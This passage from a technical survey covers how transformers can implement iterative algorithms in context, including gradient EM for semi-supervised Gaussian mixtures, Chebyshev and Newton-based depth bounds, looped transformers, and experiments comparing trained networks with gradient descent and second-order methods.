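where $U$ is the set of unlabelled points and the step size $\eta_t = \alpha/(T'+t)$ shrinks over time. The middle term is a gradient EM step on the unlabelled points. The last term sets the starting means: in the first pass, $s_i^{(0)}$ is the sum of the labelled points of class $i$ times $C/N$, and in all later passes the term is zero.

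The responsibilities $p_{ij}$ come from a softmax over the means of all passes so far:

$$p_{ij}^{(t)} = \frac{\sum_{\tau=0}^{t} \exp\big(-|\mu_i^{(\tau)} - x_j|^2/2\sigma^2 + b\tau\big)}{\sum_{\tau=0}^{t}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \exp\big(-|\mu_c^{(\tau)} - x_j|^2/2\sigma^2 + b\tau\big)} .$$

Old means stay in the prompt, so the term $b\tau$ is added to each mean's score to favour newer ones. Here $\tau$ is the number of the pass that produced the mean. As $b$ grows, the weight on older means goes to zero and $p_{ij}$ approaches the usual responsibility.

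### Four layers for one update

| Layer | Attention | Which tokens read which | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Softmax | Data tokens read the mean tokens | Responsibilities |
| 2 | Linear | Mean tokens read the unlabelled points | Total responsibility, used to shrink the old mean |
| 3 | Linear | Mean tokens read the unlabelled points | Sum of the points, weighted by responsibility |
| 4 | ReLU | Mean tokens read the labelled points | Starting means, in the first pass only |

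After layer 1, an MLP erases the responsibilities of the labelled points. The MLP of layer 2 then computes one part of the gradient by subtracting the old mean times its total responsibility, and layer 3 computes the other part by adding the weighted data. Layer 4 acts only in the first pass. Its score is $\max(e_i^\top y_j - \tau, 0)$, where the label $y_j$ is a vector with a single 1 in the position of the point's class. In the first pass, $\tau$ is 0, so the score is 1 for labelled points of class $i$. In every later pass, $\tau$ is at least 1, so the score is 0.

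Suppose the four unlabelled points are again −2, −1, 1 and 3, with unit variance, and one labelled point per class gives starting means of −1 and 1. (Read literally, the update also adds a small multiple of the average unlabelled point in the first pass, but the description of the layers omits this term.) With a step size of 1, the next pass moves the means to −1.183 and 1.426, about half as far as an exact EM step would. Under the latest means alone, the second class's responsibility for the third point is then 0.908. The network also gives 0.908 with $b = 5$, but with $b = 1$ the older means lower it to 0.859.

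No layer divides by a class's total responsibility, so this is gradient EM and not EM in the narrow sense.

The construction also needs attention without a causal mask, because a mask would prevent the data tokens from attending to the means generated after them. Liu and Yang use an encoder, in which all tokens can attend to one another, and recompute every token in each pass.

### How much the unlabelled points help

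Liu and Yang prove that, with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, the total squared error of the means is at most

$$c\,\frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{N + \sqrt[4]{M}}$$

after enough passes, where $c$ is a constant. The number of passes has to be at least $\sqrt[4]{M}$. In this bound, 10,000 unlabelled points add 10 to the denominator, as much as 10 labelled points would.

The fourth root comes more from the proof than from how useful the unlabelled data are. An average over $M$ points typically differs from its expectation by order $1/\sqrt{M}$. The proof requires a failure probability as small as $e^{-\sqrt{M}}$ at this step, which weakens the bound to $M^{-1/4}$. With a fixed failure probability, the same argument would give roughly $\sqrt{M}$ in the denominator, so 10,000 unlabelled points would count as much as 100 labelled ones.

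The proof also requires the number of unlabelled points to grow at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of labelled points, because it sets $M = (t + T')^4$ and chooses $T'$ in proportion to $N$. It further assumes that the clusters are far enough apart, a condition missing from the theorem.

Liu and Yang use the bound on the means to show that the classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate by at most order $1/\sqrt{N + \sqrt[4]{M}}$. They compare this with a worst-case lower bound on this excess, of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, for any method that uses only the labelled points. Because the constants are unknown, this comparison proves an advantage only when $\sqrt[4]{M}$ is much larger than $N$.

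The update doesn't make full use of the labelled data. Ordinary EM for partly labelled data keeps the labelled points in every M-step, with a responsibility of 1 for their own class. Here, after the first pass, they affect the means only through their starting values. If the passes continued indefinitely, the means would settle at a stationary point of the likelihood of the unlabelled data, and the labels would only have determined which one.

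### Training only the first layer

Liu and Yang also prove a theorem about training a small part of the network. They fix the last three layers at their constructed values and train the first, whose attention scores contain a $d \times d$ matrix $W$. Training uses teacher forcing, so the network receives the means from a reference algorithm, gradient EM, in place of its own earlier output. The loss compares the network's responsibilities with those of gradient EM.

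According to the theorem, gradient descent on the expected loss makes $W$ converge to the inverse of the noise covariance, with the squared distance between them shrinking by a constant factor per step. The construction uses this inverse, so the trained layer would compute the correct responsibilities.

The proof does not cover the random start stated in the assumption, where the entries of $W$ are independent draws from a normal distribution. It starts from $W = wI$ and relies on $W$ remaining a multiple of the identity. Since the noise covariance is $\sigma^2 I$, training then only has to learn a single number, $w = 1/\sigma^2$.

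Another step in the proof fails even for $W = wI$. It replaces the expected product of any two responsibilities, including the square of a single one, with $1/C^2$. This is correct only if every point is always equally likely to belong to every class. The data would then contain no information about the classes.

Multiplying the squared-length term in the scores by $w$ as well restores the convergence result. All scores are then linear in $w$, so the cross-entropy loss is convex. The loss is lowest at $w = 1/\sigma^2$, where the network's responsibilities match the reference, so gradient descent with small enough steps converges to that value. This result shows that gradient descent can learn the noise level when the rest of the EM procedure is already in place.

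### An experiment with five labelled points

Liu and Yang's experiment used three classes in three dimensions, with five labelled points and five generated steps. The number of unlabelled points was 1, 10 or 20, and the noise variance was 0.7 or 1.5. They trained four-layer networks with the constructed architecture for 15,000 steps of 64 random prompts each, and repeated every setting five times. With more unlabelled points, the estimated means were closer to the truth and more labels were correct. The gain was larger at the lower noise level.

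These problems are well outside the theorem's range. Liu and Yang drew the class means from a standard normal distribution, so two means are typically about 2.4 apart, which is two to three standard deviations of the noise. Twenty unlabelled points would add only 2.1 to the denominator of the error bound.

Five labels are also too few for the starting formula to work well. It divides by the expected number of labelled points per class, $N/C = 5/3$, rather than the actual number. A class with one labelled point therefore starts at 0.6 times that point, and a class with none starts at zero. If the labels are drawn uniformly, as in the model, 38 per cent of prompts have no labelled point for at least one class.

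The case with one unlabelled point is meant to represent ordinary in-context learning, but it is a weak baseline for this update. After the first pass, the labelled points have no further influence, and each step pulls the means towards the single unlabelled point. Liu and Yang report that their network also beats the Bayes-optimal classifier restricted to the labelled points, which is better evidence that the network gains from the unlabelled data.

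### Unlabelled data in linear transformers

Concurrent work by Li and colleagues, *When and how unlabeled data provably improve in-context learning* (2025), also studies prompts that mix labelled and unlabelled points. According to Liu and Yang, that paper analyses a linear transformer without nonlinear activations on two classes, in the limit of infinitely many unlabelled points. Liu and Yang use softmax attention, allow any number of classes and give a bound for finite samples.

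A short calculation shows how linear attention can use unlabelled points, and why it needs more than one layer. Suppose that the classes are centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, that labels are 1 or −1, and that unlabelled points have a 0 in the label slot. A linear attention layer that sums labels times inputs obtains a vector $v$ from the labelled points alone, because each unlabelled point contributes zero. The layer can, however, write the prediction $x_j^\top v$ into each empty slot. The next layer then includes the unlabelled points in its sum, which adds

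$$\sum_j (x_j^\top v)\, x_j = \Big(\sum_j x_j x_j^\top\Big) v .$$

A looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, can continue in this way, multiplying by the same matrix each time. If the noise is equal in all directions, the repeated multiplication turns the vector towards the line through the class means, as in He and colleagues' network for two clusters.

Suppose $\mu = (2, 0)$, the noise has unit variance and the labelled points give $v = (1, 1)$, which is 45 degrees from $\mu$. With unlimited unlabelled data, the average of $x_j x_j^\top$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 5 and 1. Multiplying $v$ by this matrix once gives $(5, 1)$, about 11 degrees from $\mu$, and multiplying again gives $(25, 1)$, about 2 degrees from $\mu$.

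EM for the same problem replaces $v$ with the average of $\tanh(x_j^\top v)\,x_j$. The linear version leaves out the $\tanh$, so it recovers the direction of $\mu$ but not its length. For two equally common classes, the direction is enough to label the points.

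## How many iterations fit into a network

Every construction so far uses at least one layer for each iteration, so a network's depth limits how many iterations it can run. In the two-step regression example, each layer multiplies the residuals by 0.75. A hundredfold reduction therefore takes 17 layers, since $0.75^{16}$ is slightly above 0.01.

The example is slow only because its step size is small. The mean of $x^2$ in that prompt is 2.5, so a step of 0.4 instead of 0.1 would reach the solution in one layer. But the same step size has to work for every prompt. If the mean of $x^2$ can lie anywhere between 1 and 100, any step above 2/100 makes the error grow when the mean is 100. With the best compromise, 2/101, each layer still leaves 98 per cent of the error at either end of the range, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes 231 layers.

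With several input dimensions, the same problem arises within a single prompt. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $S$, the matrix of averaged products $x_i x_i^\top$. With the best fixed step size, each step multiplies the slowest-shrinking part of the error by $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$, so the number of layers needed grows in proportion to $\kappa$.

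For EM, the rate depends on how much the clusters overlap. Take two equally common clusters of unit variance, centred at $-m$ and $m$, with unlimited data. Linearising the EM update around the true parameters shows that each iteration multiplies the slowest part of the error by

$$4\,(1+m^2)\;\mathbb{E}\big[w_1(x)\,w_2(x)\big].$$

The product of the two responsibilities is large only for points that could belong to either cluster. The error that shrinks most slowly is a shift of both centres together, partly offset by a change in the mixture weights.

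| Distance between centres, in standard deviations | Error left after one iteration | Iterations for a hundredfold reduction | Layers, at two per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 44 | 88 |
| 4 | 34% | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 4% | 2 | 4 |

### Different steps in different layers

A network without shared weights can use a different step size in each layer. Suppose the eigenvalues of $S$ lie between 1 and 9. Two equal steps of 0.2 leave up to 64 per cent of the error. Steps of 0.460 and 0.128 leave at most 47 per cent, although the first step more than triples the error at eigenvalue 9.

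These two numbers come from Chebyshev polynomials. After $L$ layers with step sizes $a_1, \dots, a_L$, the error at an eigenvalue $s$ has been multiplied by

$$(1 - a_1 s)(1 - a_2 s)\cdots(1 - a_L s).$$

This is a polynomial of degree $L$ that equals 1 at $s = 0$ and should be close to zero over the whole range of eigenvalues. Rescaled Chebyshev polynomials have the smallest possible maximum on that range. For eigenvalues between 1 and 100, they cut the number of layers from 231 to 27, and no other choice of step sizes needs fewer.

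Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, turned this into upper and lower bounds on depth. They consider attention layers that change the labels and leave the inputs alone, and they let $\kappa$ describe the range of eigenvalues across all prompts. Such a network needs on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa}$ layers, and the Chebyshev steps achieve this. (The printed theorem puts the error at one half or more for any depth up to $\sqrt{\kappa}$. This is slightly too strong for one-dimensional inputs, where ten Chebyshev layers leave at most 26 per cent at $\kappa = 100$.)

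If the layers can also rewrite the inputs, the lower bound falls to the order of $\log \kappa$. Linear attention multiplies three quantities taken from the tokens, so the degree of the polynomial can triple with each layer instead of rising by one. Both bounds apply to linear or ReLU attention without MLPs. An MLP can approximate division, and in one dimension dividing $\sum_i x_i y_i$ by $\sum_i x_i^2$ solves the problem.

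### Newton's iteration

Newton's iteration for a matrix inverse exploits this faster growth. It improves an estimate $M$ of $S^{-1}$ by

$$M \leftarrow 2M - MSM .$$

Substituting the new $M$ gives $I - SM_{\text{new}} = (I - SM)^2$, so each iteration squares the error and, once the error is small, doubles the number of correct digits.

In the regression example, $S = 2.5$ and the correct inverse is 0.4. Newton's iteration starts from 0.1 and gives estimates of 0.175, 0.273, 0.360, 0.396 and 0.39996. Multiplying the starting value and the first two estimates by 5, the average of $y_i x_i$, gives regression weights of 0.5, 0.875 and 1.367. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 reaches the same weights after one, two and four steps. In general, $k$ Newton iterations that start from $M = \eta I$ give exactly the same result as $2^k$ gradient steps of size $\eta$.

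| Condition number $\kappa$ | Equal gradient steps | Chebyshev steps | Newton iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 | 231 | 27 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 23,026 | 265 | 15 |

The table gives the number of steps for a hundredfold reduction of the error, with the best step sizes in each case.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, proved that a transformer can run one Newton iteration per layer. (This is a different Fu from the one who interprets transformer layers as hard EM.) Next to its input $x_t$, each token holds the vector $M x_t$, so no token has to store the matrix $M$. Token $t$ uses $x_t$ as its query, and token $j$ uses $M x_j$ as both key and value. The sum over tokens is then

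$$\sum_j (x_t^\top M x_j)\, M x_j = MSM\,x_t ,$$

where $S$ now stands for the sum of the products instead of their average. Two ReLU heads with opposite signs supply the positive and negative scores and subtract half of this vector from $M x_t$. The MLP doubles the result, which gives $(2M - MSM)\,x_t$.

The network needs $k + 8$ layers to run $k$ iterations. Three of the extra layers prepare the starting estimate and five compute the prediction. The starting estimate is a multiple of $S$ rather than of the identity, which effectively squares the condition number. At $\kappa = 100$, a hundredfold reduction then takes 15 iterations instead of 8. The construction also requires attention without a causal mask, since $M x_t$ depends on all the examples from the start.

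Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, use linear attention and store the columns of the matrices in the tokens. One iteration takes two layers, or one if the matrix is symmetric. The matrix in least squares is always symmetric, so $T$ iterations plus the prediction take $T + 3$ layers. The construction needs wide tokens, with $4d + 3$ coordinates each, and the input must include three copies of the identity matrix.

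### Newton's method for logistic regression

For logistic regression, the matrix of second derivatives in Newton's method changes at every step, so the network has to invert a new matrix each time. Giannou and colleagues build the method as nested loops for a loss with the penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}|w|^2$. In each outer step, the network approximates the gradient and the second derivatives, runs $k$ iterations of the matrix inversion, and computes a step size that prevents overshooting.

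One outer step takes $11 + 2k$ layers. The number of inner iterations is at most

$$k \le 2\log \kappa_f + \log\log\frac{(1+\mu)^3}{\varepsilon^2\mu^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed per outer step and $\kappa_f$ is the largest condition number of the second derivatives. For inputs of length at most 1 and $\mu = 0.1$, $\kappa_f$ cannot exceed 3.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and logarithms to base 2, the bound allows about 8 inner iterations, or 27 layers per outer step.

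The outer loop also converges quadratically near the minimum, but only down to a floor set by the approximation errors. Lowering that floor requires a much wider network, because the width grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ while the guaranteed distance to the minimum shrinks only as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Halving this distance therefore takes 256 times the width.

Gradient steps on a similar loss need a simpler construction. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a transformer that performs on the order of $\log n$ gradient steps for multiclass logistic regression, where $n$ is the number of past observations used to predict the next one. The transformer's depth is also of order $\log n$.

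### Looping the same layers

A network can also run more iterations by applying the same layers again. The least-squares construction of von Oswald and colleagues and the Newton construction of Fu and colleagues use identical weights in every iteration, so the layers for one iteration can be looped instead of stacking copies of them. The same holds for the two EM layers of Chen and colleagues, except in the last iteration. Looping saves parameters, but each iteration still takes the same amount of computation.

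*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) took looping furthest. It describes a 13-layer softmax network whose input contains a program, memory and a scratchpad. Each pass through the layers executes one instruction, which applies a built-in function, such as matrix multiplication, to two memory locations, stores the result, and jumps to another line of the program if a chosen number is not positive.

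Newton's iteration is an eight-line program in this language, and six of its lines repeat. Each iteration therefore takes six passes through the 13 layers, or 78 layer applications. Fu and colleagues count 13 layers per iteration, but 13 layers execute only one instruction. The accuracy depends on large constants that make the softmax nearly linear for multiplication and nearly hard for copying. The same depth is also enough for gradient descent on a small neural network, because a longer computation needs more passes, not more layers. In this design, however, the prompt provides the algorithm as well as the data.

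Sharing weights rules out Chebyshev steps, so a looped gradient-descent network needs on the order of $\kappa$ loops instead of $\sqrt{\kappa}$ layers, but it is less prone to overfitting. Suppose a two-layer network trains only on one-dimensional prompts with $S = 1$ or $S = 9$. Steps of 1 and 1/9 solve both kinds exactly. On a new prompt with $S = 5$, they multiply the error by $(1-5)(1-5/9)$, about −1.8, so the error ends up larger than it started. Two loops with a step of 0.2 leave 64 per cent of the error on the training prompts but solve the new one exactly.

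In their paper on depth, Gatmiry and colleagues prove that this problem can grow exponentially with depth, even for networks with zero training loss. Looped networks avoid it if the training prompts include large eigenvalues in every direction often enough. They also prove that the average error can fall at every layer for every covariance only if all the layers share weights, which makes looped networks suited to stopping early. In the residual layout, the label slots show when to stop, because small residuals guarantee an accurate prediction.

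### Training a loop to run gradient descent

In an earlier paper from the same group, *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) study whether training finds such a loop. They train one linear attention layer, applied $L$ times, to predict the query's label. The inputs are normally distributed with covariance $\Sigma$, and the labels have no noise. The best weights perform $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with a preconditioner close to $\Sigma^{-1}$. When $\Sigma$ is the identity, training by gradient flow (the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps) brings the weights close to this optimum.

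The result assumes much of the algorithm. Most entries of the weight matrices stay at zero throughout, and the remaining ones are the preconditioner and a single vector, which the convergence theorem also fixes at zero. Training therefore has to find only the preconditioner. The theorem about the best weights further requires

$$\frac{8Ld^2}{\sqrt{n}} \le \frac{1}{4^L},$$

which for five loops in ten dimensions means about 17 trillion examples per prompt. In experiments, training converged even with fewer examples than dimensions. Networks trained with two or five loops also kept improving when they ran for longer at test time, which supports the interpretation that they had learned a step of an iterative method.

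With so many examples, $S$ almost equals $\Sigma$, so a single preconditioned step nearly solves the problem. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) point out in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* that the final loss the theorem guarantees is higher than the loss one step achieves. They sharpen the analysis so that, up to logarithmic factors, $n$ only has to grow in proportion to $d$, and $L$ in proportion to $\log d$. Under these conditions, the looped network provably beats a single step.

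*Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) removes the exponential requirement for running the algorithm, as opposed to learning it. When the examples in the prompt are well conditioned, the error of a linear looped transformer falls at least as fast as $\exp(-T/2\kappa)$, where $T$ is the number of loops.

### Generated tokens as further iterations

Huang and colleagues' main result concerns a one-layer network that generates each new estimate of the regression weights as a token. Liu and Yang's network does the same with class means. In the regression network, the last token holds the current weights $w$ and a constant 1. Its attention score with example $i$ is $w^\top x_i - y_i$, and the example's value is $-\eta x_i/n$, so attention adds exactly one gradient step to $w$. The network appends the result as a new token and repeats. The example tokens never change, so each further iteration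 requires computing only one new token, even under a causal mask.

Without generated tokens, this layer can do no better than a single gradient step. When inputs and true weights are standard normal, that step leaves a fraction $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ of the squared error, which is 34 per cent for 20 dimensions and 40 examples. Error remains because a small sample spreads out the eigenvalues of $S$, even if the inputs vary equally in all directions. With on the order of $\log d$ generated steps and somewhat more than $d$ examples, the error becomes smaller than a power of $1/d$.

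Training finds these weights under strong assumptions. Huang and colleagues use teacher forcing with the exact iterates of gradient descent at a fixed step size between 0.1 and 0.9. All irrelevant parts of the weight matrices start at zero. The two relevant matrices start out symmetric, with the same eigenvectors and the right signs, and one entry stays fixed at its correct value. Gradient flow on the expected loss then reaches a training loss of $\epsilon$ in time of order $\log d + \log(1/\epsilon)$.

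Gatmiry and colleagues train their looped network on only the final answer, while Huang and colleagues train theirs on every intermediate step. The theorem of Huang and colleagues is therefore about learning to imitate gradient descent rather than discovering it. At test time the network has to continue from its own slightly wrong estimates, but they prove that these errors do not build up and that the network can run for more steps than in training. It also works for inputs with a different covariance, as long as the eigenvalues stay safely within the range where gradient descent converges.

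### When later layers depend on earlier results

Depth can help for a reason other than a large condition number. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, treat a forward pass as a series of measurements. Each layer pools a limited number of numbers across the tokens, and the result can influence what the next layer pools. For a fair comparison, they keep the total fixed by matching $L$ layers that pool $d$ numbers each with one layer that pools $dL$ numbers.

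In linear regression with standard normal inputs and a normal distribution over the true weights, the deeper network has no advantage. The remaining uncertainty depends on which directions have been measured but not on the measured values, so all the directions can be fixed in advance without loss. This does not contradict the depth bounds of Gatmiry and colleagues, because this analysis assumes unlimited examples and a fixed covariance, so there is no unknown matrix to invert.

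The deeper network does better when the possible tasks form a tree. In Raj and Reddy's example, every branching point has its own coordinate, and the true weight vector combines the coordinates along one path from the root to a leaf. A tree with ten levels of branching has 1,023 coordinates. A ten-layer network can follow the path with one measurement per layer, using each result to choose the next coordinate. A single layer has to fix its ten measurements in advance, without any information about the path.

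EM is also adaptive, since the centres from one iteration determine how much each data point counts in the next. Gradient descent on least squares is less so. Its later steps depend on earlier ones, but they are all functions of the same two sums, $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ and $\sum_i y_i x_i$. A wide enough layer could compute both sums at once, and MLPs could do the remaining computation.

### Width, heads and numerical precision

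Extra iterations help only while the algorithm's remaining error is larger than the network's approximation error. Suppose the MLPs in the EM construction add an error of 0.01 per iteration. For clusters four standard deviations apart, these errors accumulate to at most about 0.015, and further iterations help little after the first five or six. For clusters two standard deviations apart, the bound is about 0.10. Overlapping clusters therefore require more iterations, and each iteration must be more accurate.

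Making each iteration more accurate requires wider MLPs in the EM construction and more heads in Bai and colleagues' construction for logistic regression. Exact constructions for least squares do not need the extra width or heads, but they still depend on the precision of the arithmetic.

Many language models store tokens in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds numbers by up to about 0.4 per cent. In Newton's iteration, this rounding can change $I - SM$ by about $\kappa$ times as much in the worst case. That is 0.4 at $\kappa = 100$ and more than 1 at $\kappa = 10{,}000$, where squaring the error no longer reduces it. Fifteen layers may be enough for $\kappa = 10{,}000$ in exact arithmetic, but with rounding the guarantee requires a more precise number format.

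## What small trained transformers compute

The depth, width and precision of a network limit which algorithms it can run, but training may produce weights that use the layers differently from any construction. To find out what training produces, several groups trained small transformers from scratch on artificial problems and compared them with candidate algorithms. The regression experiments date from 2022 and 2023, but they introduced many of the tests still in use.

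### One trained layer and one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts of ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs. The input coordinates were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the true weights were random, and the labels had no noise. Every training step used new problems. For comparison, they took one gradient step from $w = 0$, with the step size that gave the lowest average loss over 10,000 problems.

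On new problems, the trained layer and the constructed one made almost the same predictions. Their sensitivities, the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the query's input, also agreed. Because the prediction is linear in that input, the sensitivity is the weight vector that the layer implicitly uses. The trained weights matched the constructed weights up to a rescaling, and averaging the two sets gave a network with the same loss.

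The trained layer and the gradient step also fail on the same inputs, which would be unlikely if they worked differently. The best step size for these problems is about 1.5, and one step of that size gives about half the squared error of predicting zero. If the inputs are twice as large, the same step gives about five times the squared error of predicting zero. The trained layer's loss rose outside the training range just as the gradient step's did. When von Oswald and colleagues applied the layer repeatedly and damped each update, its loss fell as it does under damped gradient descent, although training had applied the layer only once.

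The match is less surprising because a linear attention layer can compute so little. Ahn and colleagues proved that for normally distributed inputs, the best such layer performs a preconditioned gradient step. The experiment therefore shows that training finds the optimum of a very restricted network, but it gives little evidence about which algorithm a network would learn if it could run several.

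The layout of the tokens also affects what the network computes. When inputs and labels had separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two. Shortly before the network's loss dropped, each token's state after the first layer began to depend strongly on the neighbouring token. Von Oswald and colleagues take this as evidence that the first layer copies each input and its label into one token and the second performs the gradient step. Training succeeded only when the first layer had a softmax.

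### Deeper networks are faster than gradient descent

The trained linear networks, with either two looped layers or five separate ones, had a lower loss than the same number of plain gradient steps. They closely matched GD++, the variant in which each layer also changes the inputs. GD++ needed one step size and one value of $\gamma$ to match the looped network, and a separate pair for each layer to match the five-layer network. Averaging the trained and constructed weights raised the loss in the five-layer case, so the evidence for that match comes only from predictions and sensitivities.

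Fu and colleagues studied a network much closer to a language model, with 12 layers, eight heads per layer, softmax attention and a causal mask. They trained it on up to 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs. To follow its progress through the layers, they froze the network and fitted a new linear read-out to each one. They then compared each layer's pattern of errors with that of a known algorithm to find how many steps gave the closest match.

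Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the model grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. By the last few layers, the model had practically reached the least-squares solution.

The result also held for badly conditioned inputs. Fu and colleagues gave half the directions a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1, and chose new random directions for every prompt, so no preconditioner stored in the weights could suit all the prompts. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, while the network performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as for well-conditioned inputs.

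Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, one that corrects for curvature. The evidence does not establish that it runs Newton's iteration, because BFGS, which estimates second derivatives from successive gradients, matched the layers in a similar way. Their construction cannot explain the result either, because it would fit only four iterations into 12 layers and does not work with a causal mask.

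### How both results can be right

At one layer, the two accounts do not conflict, because Newton's iteration can start from the result of a single gradient step. They differ more as depth grows, but so do GD++ and plain gradient descent. Suppose the matrix $XX^\top$ of the example inputs has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1. A first gradient step of size 1 removes the error in the direction with eigenvalue 1. The table shows how much error remains in the other direction.

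| Layers | Plain gradient descent | Gradient step, then one Newton iteration per layer | GD++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 81% | 58% |
| 3 | 73% | 66% | 2% |

Here GD++ uses step sizes of 1, 4 and 16, and changes the inputs with $\gamma = 0.5$ in the first layer and $\gamma = 2$ in the second. The two eigenvalues become 0.25 and 0.090 after the first layer, and 0.063 and 0.061 after the second. The problem is therefore almost perfectly conditioned by the third layer, and the three layers make as much progress as about 38 plain gradient steps.

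So a network can take one gradient step per layer and still converge like a second-order method if it also rewrites the inputs. Vladymyrov and colleagues later found that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's iteration, which Fu and colleagues count as support for their own claim. Both sets of experiments rule out plain gradient descent for the deeper networks, and the remaining disagreement is largely about what to call the algorithm.

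### The claim that these networks are mesa-optimisers

Von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained transformers as mesa-optimisers, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for an optimiser that emerges inside a learned network. Training is one optimisation, which adjusts the network's weights, and the forward pass performs another, which fits a model to the examples in the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues use the term to mean only that the forward pass fits this model by gradient descent. It does not imply that the network has plans or any goal beyond a low regression error.

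The evidence that a single trained linear layer implements gradient descent is strong, since even its weights match those of the construction. But the layer only takes one step of a fixed size, without computing the loss or comparing possible solutions. The best evidence for calling it an optimiser is that applying it repeatedly keeps lowering the loss.

The evidence is weaker for the 12-layer network of Fu and colleagues. Its successive read-outs approach the least-squares solution at the rate of a second-order method, but they do not show where the network stores its estimate or which operations update it. A linear read-out can also recover information that later layers do not use.

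Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesise that in-context learning in language models arises through similar mechanisms, though they expect their findings to explain only a limited part of the process. Experiments on small regression networks cannot settle that hypothesis.

### A trained network that infers hidden lags

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* gives the closest match between a construction and a trained network on a task with hidden variables. D'Angelo and Flammarion trained three-layer networks with one head per layer on sequences over five symbols, in which each new symbol depends on one of the previous three, four or five. Some networks had the construction's architecture, in which layers append their outputs, and others were standard transformers with 32 coordinates per token. They trained for 500,000 steps of 128 sequences and computed the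 loss only on the prediction at the last token.

Both kinds of network predicted about as accurately as the construction and as one step of mirror descent. Their attention patterns resembled the construction's in all three layers, with high and low weights in the same places.

The construction's first layer contains the table $P$ of transition probabilities, and training recovered an approximation of it. In one network, the first row of the learned table was 0.32, 0.27, 0.35, 0.00 and 0.06, compared with true probabilities of 0.33, 0.21, 0.35, 0.01 and 0.09. Different tables can produce the same attention weights, and so the same responsibilities, because adding the same constant to all of a token's scores leaves its softmax unchanged.

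Accuracy alone is weak evidence that the update is mirror descent and not EM, because one step of each gave predictions less than 0.01 apart in the earlier example with the symbols A and B. D'Angelo and Flammarion also tuned the mirror descent step size separately for each sequence length. The architecture is stronger evidence, because the networks built like the construction have no MLP to take a logarithm. If their last layer uses the average responsibilities as attention scores, it has to exponentiate them, as mirror descent does.

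On long sequences, one mirror descent step is less accurate than the Bayes-optimal prediction, and deeper networks do better. The accuracy of five-layer networks, averaged over three training runs, closely followed that of two mirror descent steps on sequences of up to about 2,000 symbols, and some runs were slightly more accurate on long sequences. D'Angelo and Flammarion call this a comparison of performance and do not claim that the networks converge to the two-step solution. The runs that were more accurate than two steps must be computing something else, at least in part.

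### Regression mixtures stored in the weights

A network can also handle a mixture without iterating if the components never change. In 2023, Pathak and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on mixtures of linear regressions with 20-dimensional inputs. All the examples in a prompt follow the same rule $w_j$, drawn from a list of $m$ rules that stays fixed throughout training. The best prediction for the query uses the posterior mean of the weights,

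$$\hat w = \sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j w_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (w_j^\top x_i - y_i)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{m} \exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (w_l^\top x_i - y_i)^2\big)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

With 5 and 20 rules, the transformer's error matched or nearly matched this predictor's, even though the predictor was given the true rules. Pathak and colleagues also compared the transformer's predictions with those of this predictor and several alternatives. Some alternatives picked the single best-fitting rule instead of averaging, and some used rules estimated from training data by EM or by a specialised subspace method. For lists of 5, 10, 20 and 30 rules, the posterior mean with the true rules came closest to the transformer's predictions.

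Each rule's weight vector has length $\sqrt{20}$, so two rules in unrelated directions typically differ by about 6 in their prediction for one example. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, one or two examples are often enough to identify the rule. Least squares, which does not use the list, needs at least 20 examples to determine the weights.

The network can achieve this without running EM in its forward pass, by learning the rules during training and then weighting them by how well they fit each prompt, using one softmax. This description is only approximate. When Pathak and colleagues rescaled the inputs, the transformer still performed well under moderate changes but not when the scale was tripled, while the exact posterior mean was less sensitive to rescaling.

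Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study a single-layer transformer that classifies from labelled examples in *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*. (This is a different Shen from the one who tests whether language models learn by gradient descent.) They prove that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent trains this transformer to a global optimum, reducing the error by a constant factor per step. If the training and test prompts are long enough, its predictions approach the true label probabilities. The theorem does not cover clustering, where the labels are hidden.

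### Gaussian mixtures without a starting point

Chen and colleagues trained transformers to cluster unlabelled points around centres that changed with every prompt. Each network received the points and the number of components, and had to output the centres and mixture weights. It had 12 layers, four heads per layer and 128 coordinates per token. Training ran for a million steps, with 64 problems per step. Each problem had two to five components and at most 128 points, and the centres' coordinates were drawn uniformly between −5 and 5.

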